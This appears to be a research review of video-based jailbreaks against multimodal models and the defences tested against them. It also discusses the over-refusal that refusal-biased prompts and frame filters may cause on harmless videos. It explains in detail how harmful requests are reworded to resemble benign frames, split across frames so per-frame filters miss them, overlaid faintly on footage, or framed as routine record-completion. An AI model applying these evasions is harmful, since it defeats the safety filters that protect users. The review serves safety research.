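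High accuracy on these questions doesn't show that a model recognised the harm. A viewer can see that a scene has one person, indoors and without a weapon, and still miss that it shows a fraud. All four questions in *V-DEAL* test whether a model can identify what is on screen, and Wu and colleagues found that models do this much better than they explain why it is harmful.

The mix of videos may also have inflated the scores. When a video shows only text, "no weapon" and "no physical contact" are easy answers. Every model was at least 95.9% accurate on weapons, but the macro-F1 scores, which give rare answers as much weight as common ones, were only 0.73 to 0.81. The models evidently had more trouble with the less common answers.

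A second test is more convincing because it covered harm and not just visible objects. On 300 videos from *Video-SafetyBench*, the researchers checked whether each model could state the harmful intent the video conveyed. Of 1,800 responses, 1,619 (89.94%) at least partly matched a reference explanation, though a partial match is a fairly lenient standard. The rate ranged from 82.33% for Qwen2-VL-7B to 95.67% for MiniCPM-o-4.5.

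A test by Liu and colleagues suggests the same thing. They printed harmful keywords at the bottom of the videos and retested four large models. With neutral queries, ASR changed by between −3.0 and +4.2 points. If the models had often failed to identify what the footage referred to, a written label should have helped them more.

*V-DEAL*, however, measured understanding and harmful answers in separate tests. *Omni-SafetyBench* first asks the model to describe each input, then calculates ASR only for the items it described correctly. When harmful images, videos or recordings came with a text instruction, Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers to 19.76% of the items it had understood, Qwen3-Omni to 21.45% and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9.34%. These figures combine the three media, so they are not estimates for video alone, but they show that some current models produce harmful answers about material they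 can correctly describe.

Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, also scored understanding and refusal for each request. They paired 3-to-10-second clips of real first-person footage with harmful spoken queries of the kind a smart-glasses wearer might ask. Here the harm was mainly in the query. To be scored as understanding a request, a model had to identify the requested action and explain mostly correctly who would be hurt and how. The table shows how the requests divided for four of the nine models.

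| Model | Understood, refused (%) | Understood, answered (%) | Not understood, refused (%) | Not understood, answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.1 | 35.6 | 7.2 | 22.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 30.0 | 17.7 | 15.6 | 36.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 13.9 | 33.0 | 9.5 | 43.6 |

Gemini 3 Flash fits the account in *V-DEAL*, since it answered about half of the requests it understood. But in all seven open models, most unsafe answers were to requests the model had not understood. Understanding a request makes refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Across all nine models, the refusal rate was 50.2% for requests the models understood and 24.4% for those they didn't.

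The two studies disagree partly because they set different standards. Identifying the victim and how the harm would happen is harder than labelling a weapon or partly matching a stated intent. By the stricter standard, small open models have trouble with both understanding and refusal.

Research on text models makes it plausible that a model's ability to recognise harm is separate from its tendency to comply. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that removing selected weights sharply reduced harmful answers while largely preserving the ability to detect and explain harm. *Sparse Evidence, Decoupled Decisions* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in open video models, using a small set of inputs with harmful text in a frame. The models' yes-or-no judgements of harm ranked harmful inputs above harmless ones, but the first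 token of the answer still favoured compliance.

### The refusal direction

Zhang and colleagues then looked for signs of refusal inside the models. At each layer, a model represents its input as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers collected activations for text and image inputs from two other safety datasets and sorted them into refusals and everything else. If *r* is the average for refusals and *o* the average for the rest, the refusal direction at that layer is

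*w* = (*r* − *o*) / ‖*r* − *o*‖.

The double bars stand for length, so *w* always has length 1. An input with activations *h* gets the score *h* · *w*, found by multiplying each number in *h* by the matching number in *w* and adding the results. For example, if *r* − *o* were (3, 4), its length would be 5 and *w* would be (0.6, 0.8). An input with activations (2, 1) would then score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The researchers averaged this score over the four layers that best separated refusals from other responses. A higher score means the activations look more like those that accompany a refusal.

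They scored 1,250 inputs in each of the four conditions. The scale differs between models, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Model | Harmful query, no video | Neutral query, no video | Harmful query, video | Neutral query, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.080 | −0.063 | −0.094 | −0.152 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.006 | −0.114 | −0.125 | −0.134 |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 30.9 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 20.7 |
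| InternVL3.5-8B | 3.7 | −19.3 | 30.2 | −0.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 42.0 | −8.1 | 49.3 | 10.8 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 23.9 | 4.2 | 16.9 | 9.7 |

In the MiniCPM and Intern models, adding the video to a neutral query raised the score, but not to the level of a harmful query without a video. Zhang and colleagues infer that these models register harmful footage, but that it activates refusal less strongly than harmful text does. In the two Qwen models, adding the video lowered the score, which they interpret as an even weaker link between footage and refusal.

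There is fairly good evidence that the direction measures refusal. With directions learned from text and images, a randomly chosen refusal among new responses about videos scored higher than a randomly chosen non-refusal 85% to 96% of the time. Random directions did clearly worse. The scores are less reliable for comparing inputs with and without a video. InternVL3.5-8B scored far higher on harmful queries with a video than without one, yet it refused 53.1% of those with a video and 82.7% of those without. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, harmful and neutral queries with a video had almost the same average score, although the model refused 61.9% of the harmful queries and 19.8% of the neutral ones.

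One possible cause is that attaching any video shifts the activations. D'Incà and colleagues had to remove a component shared by all images before their refusal direction could separate unsafe images from safe ones. *V-DEAL* has no harmless videos that could be used to estimate such a component. The Qwen models' lower scores may therefore be due more to the presence of a video than to a failure to react to its content. The neutral queries without a video are also a poor baseline, especially for Qwen2-VL-7B, which declined nearly all of them.

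### A prompt that nearly eliminates harmful answers

If the models detect the harm but answer anyway, telling them to refuse should help. Zhang and colleagues added a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's query. In it, they told the model to examine both the video and the question, base its decision on what the video showed, and refuse if there was any realistic chance of harm. In a second version, they added eight example exchanges after the instruction.

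The researchers tested the prompts on 2,510 of the videos with neutral queries. The average attack success rate was 0.80% with the instruction alone and 0.09% with the examples. Without either, it was 48.33% on the full set. The average refusal rate rose from 14% to 81% with the instruction alone and to 87% with the examples. InternVideo2.5-8B refused all 2,510 requests when given the examples.

Zhang and colleagues report no test of how often the prompted models refused harmless videos, which is a serious gap because a model that refused everything would have a perfect ASR of 0%. The instruction was to refuse when unsure, and all eight examples were refusals. One example used the video of the first aid kit, so the models might well refuse an ordinary first-aid lesson too.

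Qwen2.5-VL-7B behaved differently. With the instruction alone, its ASR fell to 0.28%, although it refused only 36.8% of requests. The judge model labelled most of its other answers safe. But the prompt also prohibited step-by-step guidance on risky subjects, so those answers may have been safe because they were vague.

Another problem is that the examples came from *Video-SafetyBench*, which also supplied some of the test videos. This matters little for the main result, because the instruction worked nearly as well without the examples.

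Liu and colleagues tested a shorter system prompt that told models to reject dangerous, illegal or malicious content, but it worked much less well. It reduced the neutral-query ASR from 74.0% to 60.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from 68.0% to 56.3% for InternVL2.5-78B and from 80.7% to 78.2% for LLaVA-OneVision-72B. The comparison is rough because the models were larger and some of the test videos were different. Still, it suggests that the prompt in *V-DEAL* worked partly because it strongly biased models towards refusal, and not only because it reminded them to look at the video.

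Zhang and colleagues also compare their prompt with the training method in *SEA*. Lu and colleagues searched for artificial activations that a model processes as harmful footage, then used them with written examples to train the model to refuse. On Qwen2-VL-7B, the better version of *SEA* had an average ASR of 0.34%, compared with 0.14% for Zhang and colleagues' prompt without examples. But the 0.34% includes queries with no video, which had the highest ASR. The average for the three kinds of video alone was about 0.19%.

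Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Lu and colleagues also tested ordinary video ability. Scores on one general benchmark fell only slightly after training, from 63.6% to 62.3%. A model that refused most harmless videos would have lost far more. But such benchmarks seldom include harmless footage that looks risky, so they can miss over-refusal limited to those videos. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which measures over-refusal in image models, counts outright refusals separately from answers that help while leaving out the dangerous part. A similar test with videos of first-aid lessons, news reports and kitchen knives would show how much the prompt in *V-DEAL* reduces a model's helpfulness to ordinary users.

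### Videos that are harmful from start to finish

The videos in *V-DEAL* don't embed harmful footage in benign footage. Each was made around a harmful request, and all eight frames usually belong to the same short scene or piece of writing. A ten-second harmful clip inside a two-minute cooking video would be much harder to recognize. If the eight frames were about 15 seconds apart, none would come from the clip in a third of cases. Assuming every harmful answer depends on the clip, an attack success rate (ASR) of 48% would then fall to about 32%, even if one frame worked as well as eight.

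The neutral query could also work differently in a longer video. The model can easily identify what the query refers to in a short video with one subject, but in a longer one the reference might be ambiguous, or the query might direct the model's attention to a clip it would otherwise have ignored.

The third kind of video in the *SEA* benchmark, five seconds of footage followed by three seconds of text, comes closest to an inserted segment. Lu and colleagues tested these videos on four models and found attack success rates 18 to 54 percentage points higher than for the footage alone. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the rate rose from 20.18% to 71.13%, although another table in the paper gives 64.42% and 69.24% for what appears to be the same comparison. Because the footage already depicts the harmful subject, these results show the effect of adding text to harmful footage, not of hiding text in an innocuous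 video.

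## Harmful instructions written across consecutive frames

An attacker can also leave the footage harmless and write the whole request on the frames, using full display, split display or wording that changes from frame to frame. The table illustrates each arrangement with a harmless request.

| Arrangement | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated (full display) | How do I bake bread? | How do I bake bread? | How do I bake bread? |
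| Reworded | How do I bake bread? | How do bakers make a loaf? | What turns dough into bread? |
| Divided (split display) | How do I | bake | bread? |

When each frame repeats or rewords the full request, the model can follow it and a safety filter can recognise it from a single frame. When the request is split across frames, the model has to join the parts, and a filter that checks frames one at a time never receives the whole request.

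Divided text also depends more on frame sampling. If each part stays on screen for one second, a model that samples one frame per second receives every part, while a model that samples one every two seconds receives only about half.

In all the attacks below, the typed prompt directs the model to the writing on screen without repeating the request.

### VideoJail and its jigsaw variant

The workshop paper *VideoJail* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presented an early jailbreak designed for video. The attack used video generators to amplify the harmful content of images, embedded a harmful request in the video and added a typed prompt that drew the model's attention to it. The average attack success rate was 96.53% for LLaVA-Video and 96.00% for Qwen2-VL, both open models from 2024.

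Some commercial models could detect harmful imagery, so the researchers also developed a variant that breaks the content into jigsaw-like pieces, which the model has to reassemble. This variant had an average attack success rate of 92.13% against Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Wang and colleagues later tested the jigsaw variant, VideoJail-Pro, on five models and got much lower rates: 0.3% for VideoLLaMA2-7B, 2.1% for Qwen2-VL-7B, and between 20.0% and 23.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers attribute the uneven results to some models' limited ability to solve the puzzle. VideoLLaMA2 and Qwen2-VL may therefore look safe only because they couldn't read the request.

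GPT-4.1-nano could read the scrambled text at least sometimes. In an example that Wang and colleagues printed, the model identified the subject as fake licence plates, declined to complete the text and invited the user to share a different puzzle.

The 92.13% and 23.1% figures for Gemini come from different generations of the model and probably from different requests, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much Google's safety training improved.

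*Scene Jail* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran VideoJail on eight models from 2025 and 2026, apparently without the jigsaw. On HADES, a set of 750 harmful requests, the attack success rate ranged from 23.7% for GPT-4.1 to 84.0% for InternVL3.5-8B.

A ranking of 23 models in *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that commercial models tend to resist such attacks better. The ranking is based partly on resistance to VideoJail and to two image attacks converted to video. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first, GPT-4o second and LLaVA-Video-7B 21st. Gemini 1.5 Flash came fifth, despite the jigsaw variant's high success rate against it. The ranking also counts deepfake detection, so it is only a rough measure of resistance to these attacks.

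### Reworded frames chosen to resemble harmless ones

Wang and colleagues developed their own attack, Safety-Proximal Typographic Videos (SPTV), from a measurement on Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. They compared each model's internal representations of harmful and harmless text videos, and recorded how likely the model was to begin its answer with a refusal. The more similar the two representations were, the less likely a refusal was. For videos that repeated a single frame, the correlation had a strength of 0.56 in Qwen2-VL and 0.83 in Qwen2.5-VL, where 1 would be perfect.

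The attack searches for harmful frames that resemble harmless ones. For each harmful request, a language model writes two sets of questions on the same topic, one that rewords the request and one that is harmless. The attack turns each question into an image of text, and an image encoder converts each image into a vector. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum.

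The attack then pairs each harmless image with a different harmful one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. Let *s*ᵢ be the vector of harmless image *i*, and let σ(*i*) be the number of the harmful image paired with it, whose vector is *u*. With *N* images in each set, the matching chooses the pairing σ that maximises

Σᵢ cos(*s*ᵢ, *u*_σ(*i*)), summed over *i* = 1, …, *N*.

Suppose there are two harmless images, A and B, and two harmful ones, 1 and 2. The similarities are 0.90 for A and 1, 0.85 for A and 2, 0.88 for B and 1, and 0.70 for B and 2. Pairing A with 1 leaves B with 2, for a total similarity of 1.60. Pairing A with 2 and B with 1 gives 1.73, so the attack uses the second pairing, even though A and 1 are the most similar pair.

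Finally, the attack keeps the harmful images from the most similar pairs and shows them as successive frames of the video. It uses the harmless images only for comparison.

Wang and colleagues compared SPTV with repeated text and with VideoJail's jigsaw variant. They used 2,000 requests for the three open models and 160 for the two commercial ones.

| Model | Repeated text, ASR (%) | Reworded text (SPTV), ASR (%) | Jigsaw, ASR (%) |
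|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 36.0 | 37.0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 34.1 | 44.1 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.4 | 37.1 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 28.1 | 33.8 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.6 | 30.0 | 23.1 |
| Average | 28.6 | 36.4 | 13.4 |

SPTV had the highest success rate for every model, but it beat repeated text by only one percentage point for VideoLLaMA2-7B and about nine requests for GPT-4.1-nano. The average was 36.4%, but rates varied widely by topic. For Qwen2-VL-7B, SPTV succeeded with 91.2% of malware requests but only 7.8% of requests for health advice, compared with 23.5% for repeated text on health advice.

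In a further test on Qwen2.5-VL, the matching itself added little. According to Wang and colleagues, the ASR was 25.0% with one repeated frame, 35.6% with randomly chosen rewordings and 38.8% with matched ones. These percentages fit a sample of 160 requests, which would mean that matching added about five successes. Matching the questions by the meaning of their text instead of the look of the images gave 39.3%, about one more success. Most of the gain over the repeated frame therefore appeared with random rewordings, though some of it may be due to SPTV's typed prompt, which was written for reworded frames.

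Chen and colleagues reran both kinds of video on their eight models. On HADES, the average ASR was 62.4% for SPTV and 43.8% for repeated text. On SafeBench, the 500 questions that Gong and colleagues wrote for FigStep, the averages were 41.6% and 35.5%. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B was much more vulnerable to repeated text on both sets, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues had found for the same model. On HADES, its ASR was 77.9% for repeated text and 57.3% for SPTV. Rewording seems to help attackers on average, but not reliably with every model.

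### Text laid over ordinary footage

In the tests so far, SPTV's frames contained only text. Wang and colleagues also overlaid the reworded requests, like subtitles, on clips from a public dataset of everyday videos and varied the text's opacity. They tested Qwen2.5-VL.

| Text opacity | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR (%) | 0.0 | 31.9 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 35.6 | 38.8 |

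At 0% opacity the text was invisible and the model gave no harmful answers, so the harmful answers in the other tests depended on the text. Faint text worked almost as well as solid text. If the sample was again 160 requests, the attack succeeded 62 times at 100% opacity and 51 times at 20%.

Cao and colleagues found that older models seldom reported violent footage laid over a video at 50% opacity. The models in this test evidently detected faint writing more readily, although the models and tasks differed too much for a direct comparison.

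The 38.8% rate at full opacity is the same as the rate for SPTV without any footage. Either the background made no difference or the solid overlay covered it, so the results at lower opacities are better evidence that the attack works on ordinary video.

Wang and colleagues argue that faint text evades filters that look for writing in images, but they report no filter tests on these videos and don't say whether human viewers noticed the text. The overlay also appeared throughout each clip, so the test doesn't show what would happen if the request appeared for only a few seconds of a longer video.

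### A system prompt that covers text in video

Gong and colleagues proposed a system prompt that tells the model to check images for harmful written instructions. Wang and colleagues later wrote one that also mentions video frames and covers both implied and explicit references to harm. They compared the two prompts, apparently on Qwen2.5-VL.

| System prompt | Repeated text, ASR (%) | Reworded text (SPTV), ASR (%) |
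|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 38.8 |
| Prompt for images (Gong and colleagues) | 5.6 | 35.6 |
| Prompt for images and video | 0.0 | 26.3 |

The video prompt stopped every attack that used repeated text but cut SPTV's attack success rate by only about a third, from 38.8% to 26.3%. Every SPTV frame contains a complete request, so the model didn't need to combine frames to recognise the harm. The remaining attacks may have succeeded because some rewordings were less explicit or because SPTV's typed prompt competed with the system prompt, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

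The researchers don't report how the prompt affected responses to harmless inputs. The prompt tells the model to refuse as soon as it finds text that implies harmful or illegal activity, which could easily include captions in a news report or slides in a lecture on fraud prevention.

### Whole and divided requests compared

Chen and colleagues used an attack called SceneJail to compare showing a harmful request in full with splitting it across consecutive frames. They generated five-second videos of people using objects such as notebooks, documents or screens, then added the request to the object. Both versions kept the request's original wording. For each request, the attack searched for a suitable scene and typed prompt in up to 25 attempts, and it counted as successful if any attempt worked.

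| Model | HADES, full (%) | HADES, split (%) | SafeBench, full (%) | SafeBench, split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.7 | 90.9 | 76.4 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 94.5 | 90.7 | 79.8 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 94.5 | 92.9 | 82.6 | 80.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 93.9 | 89.7 | 81.2 | 77.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 93.7 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.0 | 82.7 | 72.8 | 73.6 |
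| GPT-4.1 | 85.7 | 86.9 | 75.4 | 76.4 |
| Average | 91.5 | 89.4 | 78.9 | 76.6 |

Splitting the request across frames lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by only about two percentage points on average. On HADES, nearly all of that drop came from animal harm, where the ASR fell from 80.6% to 75.3%, and self-harm, where it fell from 94.1% to 89.3%. The ASR changed by less than 0.2 points for the other three topics, violence, financial harm and privacy.

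Split display worked slightly better than full display against both commercial models, on both sets of requests. This could be because the models' developers screened individual frames, but each difference was only four to nine requests.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled because the attack ran a separate search for each version, so the full and split videos of the same request could have different scenes and typed prompts. Repeated attempts can also hide a difference in difficulty. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would succeed 99.6% of the time, and doubling the chance to 40% would barely raise that figure.

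However, the split version doesn't seem to have needed more attempts. Its successful attacks on HADES took 2.1 attempts on average, compared with 2.5 for the full version. These averages exclude requests that never succeeded, but they suggest that current models can join text across frames easily enough to act on it.

### Filters that check individual frames

A filter can inspect frames before the model answers and block the video if one looks unsafe. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Multimodal Large Language Models using Multi-Clip Video*, tested a version that takes very little compute. Their videos consisted of four short clips related to a harmful request, with the request written at the bottom of the picture. The filter sent one random frame to the target model to judge as an image. If the model replied with an apology, the filter blocked the video.

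The filter cut the average attack success rate across four models from 67.3% to 17.4%. It almost eliminated harmful answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, where the rate fell from 73.2% to 0.6%. It was less effective on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the rate fell from 80.3% to 33.6%, and on InternVL3.5-8B, where it fell from 65.3% to 29.7%.

Chen and colleagues used the same filtering prompt on six open models but checked every frame and blocked the video if the model flagged any frame. The table compares the two studies.

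| Study | Text in the video | Frames checked | ASR without filter (%) | ASR with filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Whole request | One, at random | 67.3 | 17.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | Whole request (full display) | All | 94.0 | 0.04 |
| Chen and colleagues | Parts in successive frames (split display) | All | 91.0 | 72.3 |

When the whole request was visible, checking every frame stopped nearly every attack. Chen and colleagues also reran the multi-clip attack against their stricter filter, and its attack success rate (ASR) fell from 66.3% to 0.07%. The harmful answers that remained in the original study therefore probably occurred because the model misjudged the one frame it checked. Checking more frames gives the filter more chances to catch the same text.

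Checking a single random frame works only if the request is on screen most of the time. If the request appears for 4 seconds of a two-minute cooking video, a random frame has a 1 in 30 chance of showing it, so even a filter that never misjudged a frame would let through 29 of 30 such videos on average.

Against split display, the full check worked much less well, and the results varied by model.

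| Model | Split display, no filter, ASR (%) | Split display, every frame checked, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.9 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 90.7 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.6 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 92.9 | 55.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.7 | 89.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 89.9 | 67.2 |

In each model family, the larger model blocked more attacks. The larger models may have been better at guessing the request from a fragment, or more inclined to label frames unsafe. Even the most effective filter, Qwen3-VL-32B, stopped only about 40% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

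Chen and colleagues tried two other defences on the same models. In one, Llama Guard 3 Vision, a separate safety model, checked every frame together with the typed prompt. The ASR fell only from 94.0% to 91.5% for full display and from 91.0% to 90.8% for split display. A filter can evidently fail even when every frame contains the whole request, if the safety model doesn't treat text in an image as a request.

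The other defence added a short instruction to refuse unsafe questions. It cut the ASR to about 45% for both versions, so splitting the text across frames gave the attacker no advantage. Splitting seems to help only against filters that judge frames separately.

### Why separate checks fail on divided text

A typical frame filter gives each frame *f* a harm score *s*(*f*) and blocks the video if the highest score exceeds a threshold τ:

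maxₜ *s*(*f*ₜ) > τ.

Suppose a filter scores each frame separately and blocks a video if the highest score exceeds 0.5. If a harmful request appears whole in five frames that each score 0.9, the filter blocks the video. If the request is instead split across the five frames, with a few words in each, and they score 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the highest score is 0.3 and the video passes. Checking more frames doesn't help, because no single frame contains the whole request.

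In one of Pan and colleagues' attacks, the full harmful request appears in only one of three text frames. The attack succeeded on most of the 185 requests tested, but blurring that frame reduced successes to zero. Blurring, blanking or removing the frame that described the task still left 148 to 182 successes. A filter that recognised the one harmful frame could therefore defeat this attack, but if the request were divided across several frames, there would be no single harmful frame for it to detect.

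The harmful frame can also be hard to recognise. When Pan and colleagues replaced explicit wording with euphemisms, the attack still worked in 37 of 50 cases, so a filter that checks for forbidden words would miss many requests.

Scoring frames separately also discards their order. *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, a study of filters for AI-generated video, proves that a filter that judges a video by its highest frame score must give the same verdict when the frames are shuffled, because shuffling doesn't change the highest score. The same is true of a filter that pools information from all the frames without regard to order. If a harmful video becomes harmless when shuffled and either filter accepts the shuffled version, it must accept the original too.

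The same reasoning applies to text. Three frames reading "the dog", "chased" and "the cat" describe a different event if the first and last are swapped. But a request split across frames will often be recognisable even out of order, because the incriminating words are all still there. For many attacks of this kind, a filter would mainly need to consider the parts together, and their exact order would matter less.

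One possible remedy is to extract the writing from all sampled frames, join it in order and check it as if it were a typed request. Chen and colleagues call for defences that consider the text, the scene and the timing together, but this check is not among the three defences they tested. It would also miss any part of the instruction that appears only between two sampled frames.

Some evidence suggests that taking frame order into account helps detect harm in moving images. In the study of generated video, a detector that did so scored harmful clips higher than shuffled versions of the same clips about 74% of the time, compared with the 50% that a frame-by-frame filter achieves by chance. The study's 110 human participants distinguished them more clearly and would have blocked 70.6% of the harmful clips and 16.0% of the shuffled ones. The harm in those clips came from movement, so the figures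 don't show how well such a detector would catch harmful text divided across frames.

### What the filters cost on harmless videos

Neither Kang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report how often their filters blocked harmless videos. Their shared filtering prompt has the model look for any text or object that might suggest something harmful, illegal or dangerous, so it could flag harmless videos such as a cooking video with a large knife or a documentary about drug smuggling.

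InternVL3.5-8B blocked nearly all the attacks that showed the whole request but hardly any that split it across frames, so its filter didn't reject every frame with writing in it. But a fragment of a sentence on a notebook is an easy case, and these results are weak evidence of how the filter handles frames that contain weapons, injuries or warnings about crime.

Checking every frame also gives the filter more opportunities for a false alarm. If it wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless frames, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it blocks a harmless video with *n* frames is

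1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 1%, the filter would block about 5% of harmless videos with 5 frames, 28% with 32 frames and 70% with 120 frames, the number that Gemini receives by default from a two-minute video. Neighbouring frames usually look alike, so a real filter would tend to make the same mistake on several of them and block fewer harmless videos than this. The rate would still rise with length, and SceneJail's videos lasted only five seconds.

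Checking a single random frame keeps the false-alarm rate at 1% in this example and needs only one extra call to the model, but it would miss most short harmful segments. The developer could instead block a video only when several frames are flagged. That would reduce false alarms from isolated mistakes but let through a request that appears whole in only one sampled frame.

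## How the innocuous scene or task around a request changes the response

In SceneJail, the harmful text appears on notebooks, documents and screens that people in the footage are using. The footage may only carry the text to the model, or it may also make the model less likely to refuse. In the second case, a defence that looks only for harmful text would miss part of the attack.

### A request that looks like part of someone's work

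Chen and colleagues suggest that models interpret a visible request as part of the task the video implies, instead of judging it in isolation. A harmful question that is plainly a request on a blank screen may look like an item to complete on a page that someone is filling in. They infer this from differences in attack success between scenes, and didn't test whether the models interpret the text this way. *Contextual Image Attack* (2025) had already applied a similar idea to still images, for example by placing a request in a classroom scene.

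In SceneJail, a language model first writes a few scene descriptions without seeing the harmful requests. Each has a setting, a person, an activity and an object that can display text. The language model then rates how naturally a request would fit each scene, ignoring whether the request is harmful. The attack uses the best match or, if none is good enough, a new scene written for that request. A video generator turns the description into a clip, and software adds the request to the object.

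The attack also searches for a typed prompt to accompany the clip. It tries another prompt after each failure and changes the scene after five failures, using up to five scenes. It keeps prompts that worked with a scene available for later requests. SceneJail's success rates therefore depend on the scene, the prompt and the number of attempts.

### Separating the scene from the prompt and the retries

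Chen and colleagues varied these parts on three models, using the HADES requests in full display. The table shows the ASR for each setup.

| Setup | Qwen2.5-VL-32B (%) | Qwen3-VL-32B (%) | InternVL3.5-38B (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White background | 11.6 | 24.9 | 82.0 | 39.5 |
| Random scenes, searched prompts | 56.8 | 64.7 | 86.3 | 69.3 |
| Fitted scenes, searched prompts | 94.5 | 94.5 | 93.7 | 94.3 |
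| Fitted scenes, minimal prompt | 58.1 | 62.8 | 78.3 | 66.4 |
| Fitted scenes, fixed prompt mentioning the scene | 70.5 | 64.9 | 80.5 | 72.0 |
| One fitted scene, up to five prompts | 85.9 | 78.3 | 70.5 | 78.2 |
| Up to five fitted scenes, one prompt each | 73.7 | 73.6 | 68.9 | 72.1 |

The reported average rises by about 30 percentage points from a white background to a random scene, and by another 25 with a fitted scene. However, the white-background figures may not come from a comparable test. The researchers say they kept the prompt search in this setup, but all three figures match, to two decimal places, those for their video version of FigStep, which had no such search. With 750 requests per model, this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If the figures do come from the FigStep test, the 30-point gain compares a single attempt on a white background with up to 25 attempts on a random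 scene.

As a rough estimate, if every attempt independently had the white-background success rate, at least one of five would succeed 46% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL-32B (1 − (1 − 0.116)⁵) and 76% on Qwen3-VL-32B. One fitted scene with up to five prompts reached 85.9% and 78.3%. Retries alone therefore can't explain the result for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but they could explain nearly all of it for Qwen3-VL-32B. Retries would probably add less in practice, because some requests are much harder than others. On InternVL3.5-38B, the single fitted scene did worse than the white background.

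The comparison between random and fitted scenes is fairer because both allowed the same number of attempts. Fitted scenes did better by 37.7, 29.9 and 7.5 points on the three models. However, they also had the advantage that the attack could reuse prompts that had worked with the same scene, whereas each random scene was new. Even with only one prompt each (at most five attempts), fitted scenes beat random scenes with up to 25 attempts on both Qwen models, which is good evidence that the choice of scene matters for those models. On InternVL3.5-38B, random scenes did better in this second comparison.

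With fitted scenes and a minimal prompt that only asked the model to answer the question on screen, the average ASR was 66.4%. A fixed prompt that mentioned the scene raised it to 72.0%, and searching for prompts raised it to 94.3%. But the search also let the attack try several different prompts per scene. Repeating the fixed prompt on the same clip would have achieved little, because Chen and colleagues used settings that make a model's answers nearly repeatable. When they limited the search to one prompt per scene, the average was 72.1%, almost the same as with the fixed prompt. Most of the gain from searching therefore seems to come from trying several prompts, not from finding a better first prompt.

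Even the random scenes showed someone working with a text, so they also suggested a task. Ordinary footage may not have the same effect, since Wang and colleagues' solid text worked no better over everyday clips than without footage.

### Still images with the wording held constant

In *Scenes as an Attack Surface*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 50 harmful requests with still images. They reworded each request to go with a picture, then kept the wording fixed while changing the picture. Without a picture, Qwen3-VL-8B complied with none of the reworded requests. It complied with 40% when the picture showed one related object, 66% when it showed several, and 76% when it showed a coherent scene.

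The last step, from several objects to a scene, is the most relevant to SceneJail, but the difference was only five requests and was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27). The older LLaVA-1.5-13B complied with 44% of requests without a picture and 86% to 88% with any of the three kinds of picture. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that related visual content has an effect than that a coherent activity does.

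The pictures also showed things connected with the harmful goal, so they weren't fully innocuous. Some of the reworded requests may have made little sense without a picture, which would help explain the 0% baseline. An unrelated picture would have been a useful control. *MMJailBench* (2026) includes irrelevant and contentless images for this reason.

*Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of a picture from the effect of the task it suggests. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 200 harmful requests had an ASR of 14.5% as typed text and 3.0% to 5.5% when written over random images. Comic-strip stories built around the requests raised the ASR to between 26% and 75%, depending on the type of story. The stories also made models less likely to refuse harmless prompts, so they seem to have increased compliance generally.

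### A harmful query inside a routine task

Pan and colleagues developed an attack in which the harmful query appears as data in a record that the model has to complete. The typed instruction presents the job as routine data preparation and doesn't repeat the query. The frames contain only text, so the innocuous part is the task, not a scene.

The researchers compared this with typing the same 185 queries as plain requests.

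| Model | Typed request, ASR (%) | Record-completion task, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5 | 99.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.0 | 97.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 9.7 | 96.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.5 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 4-bit | 0.0 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, full precision | 0.0 | 78.9 |

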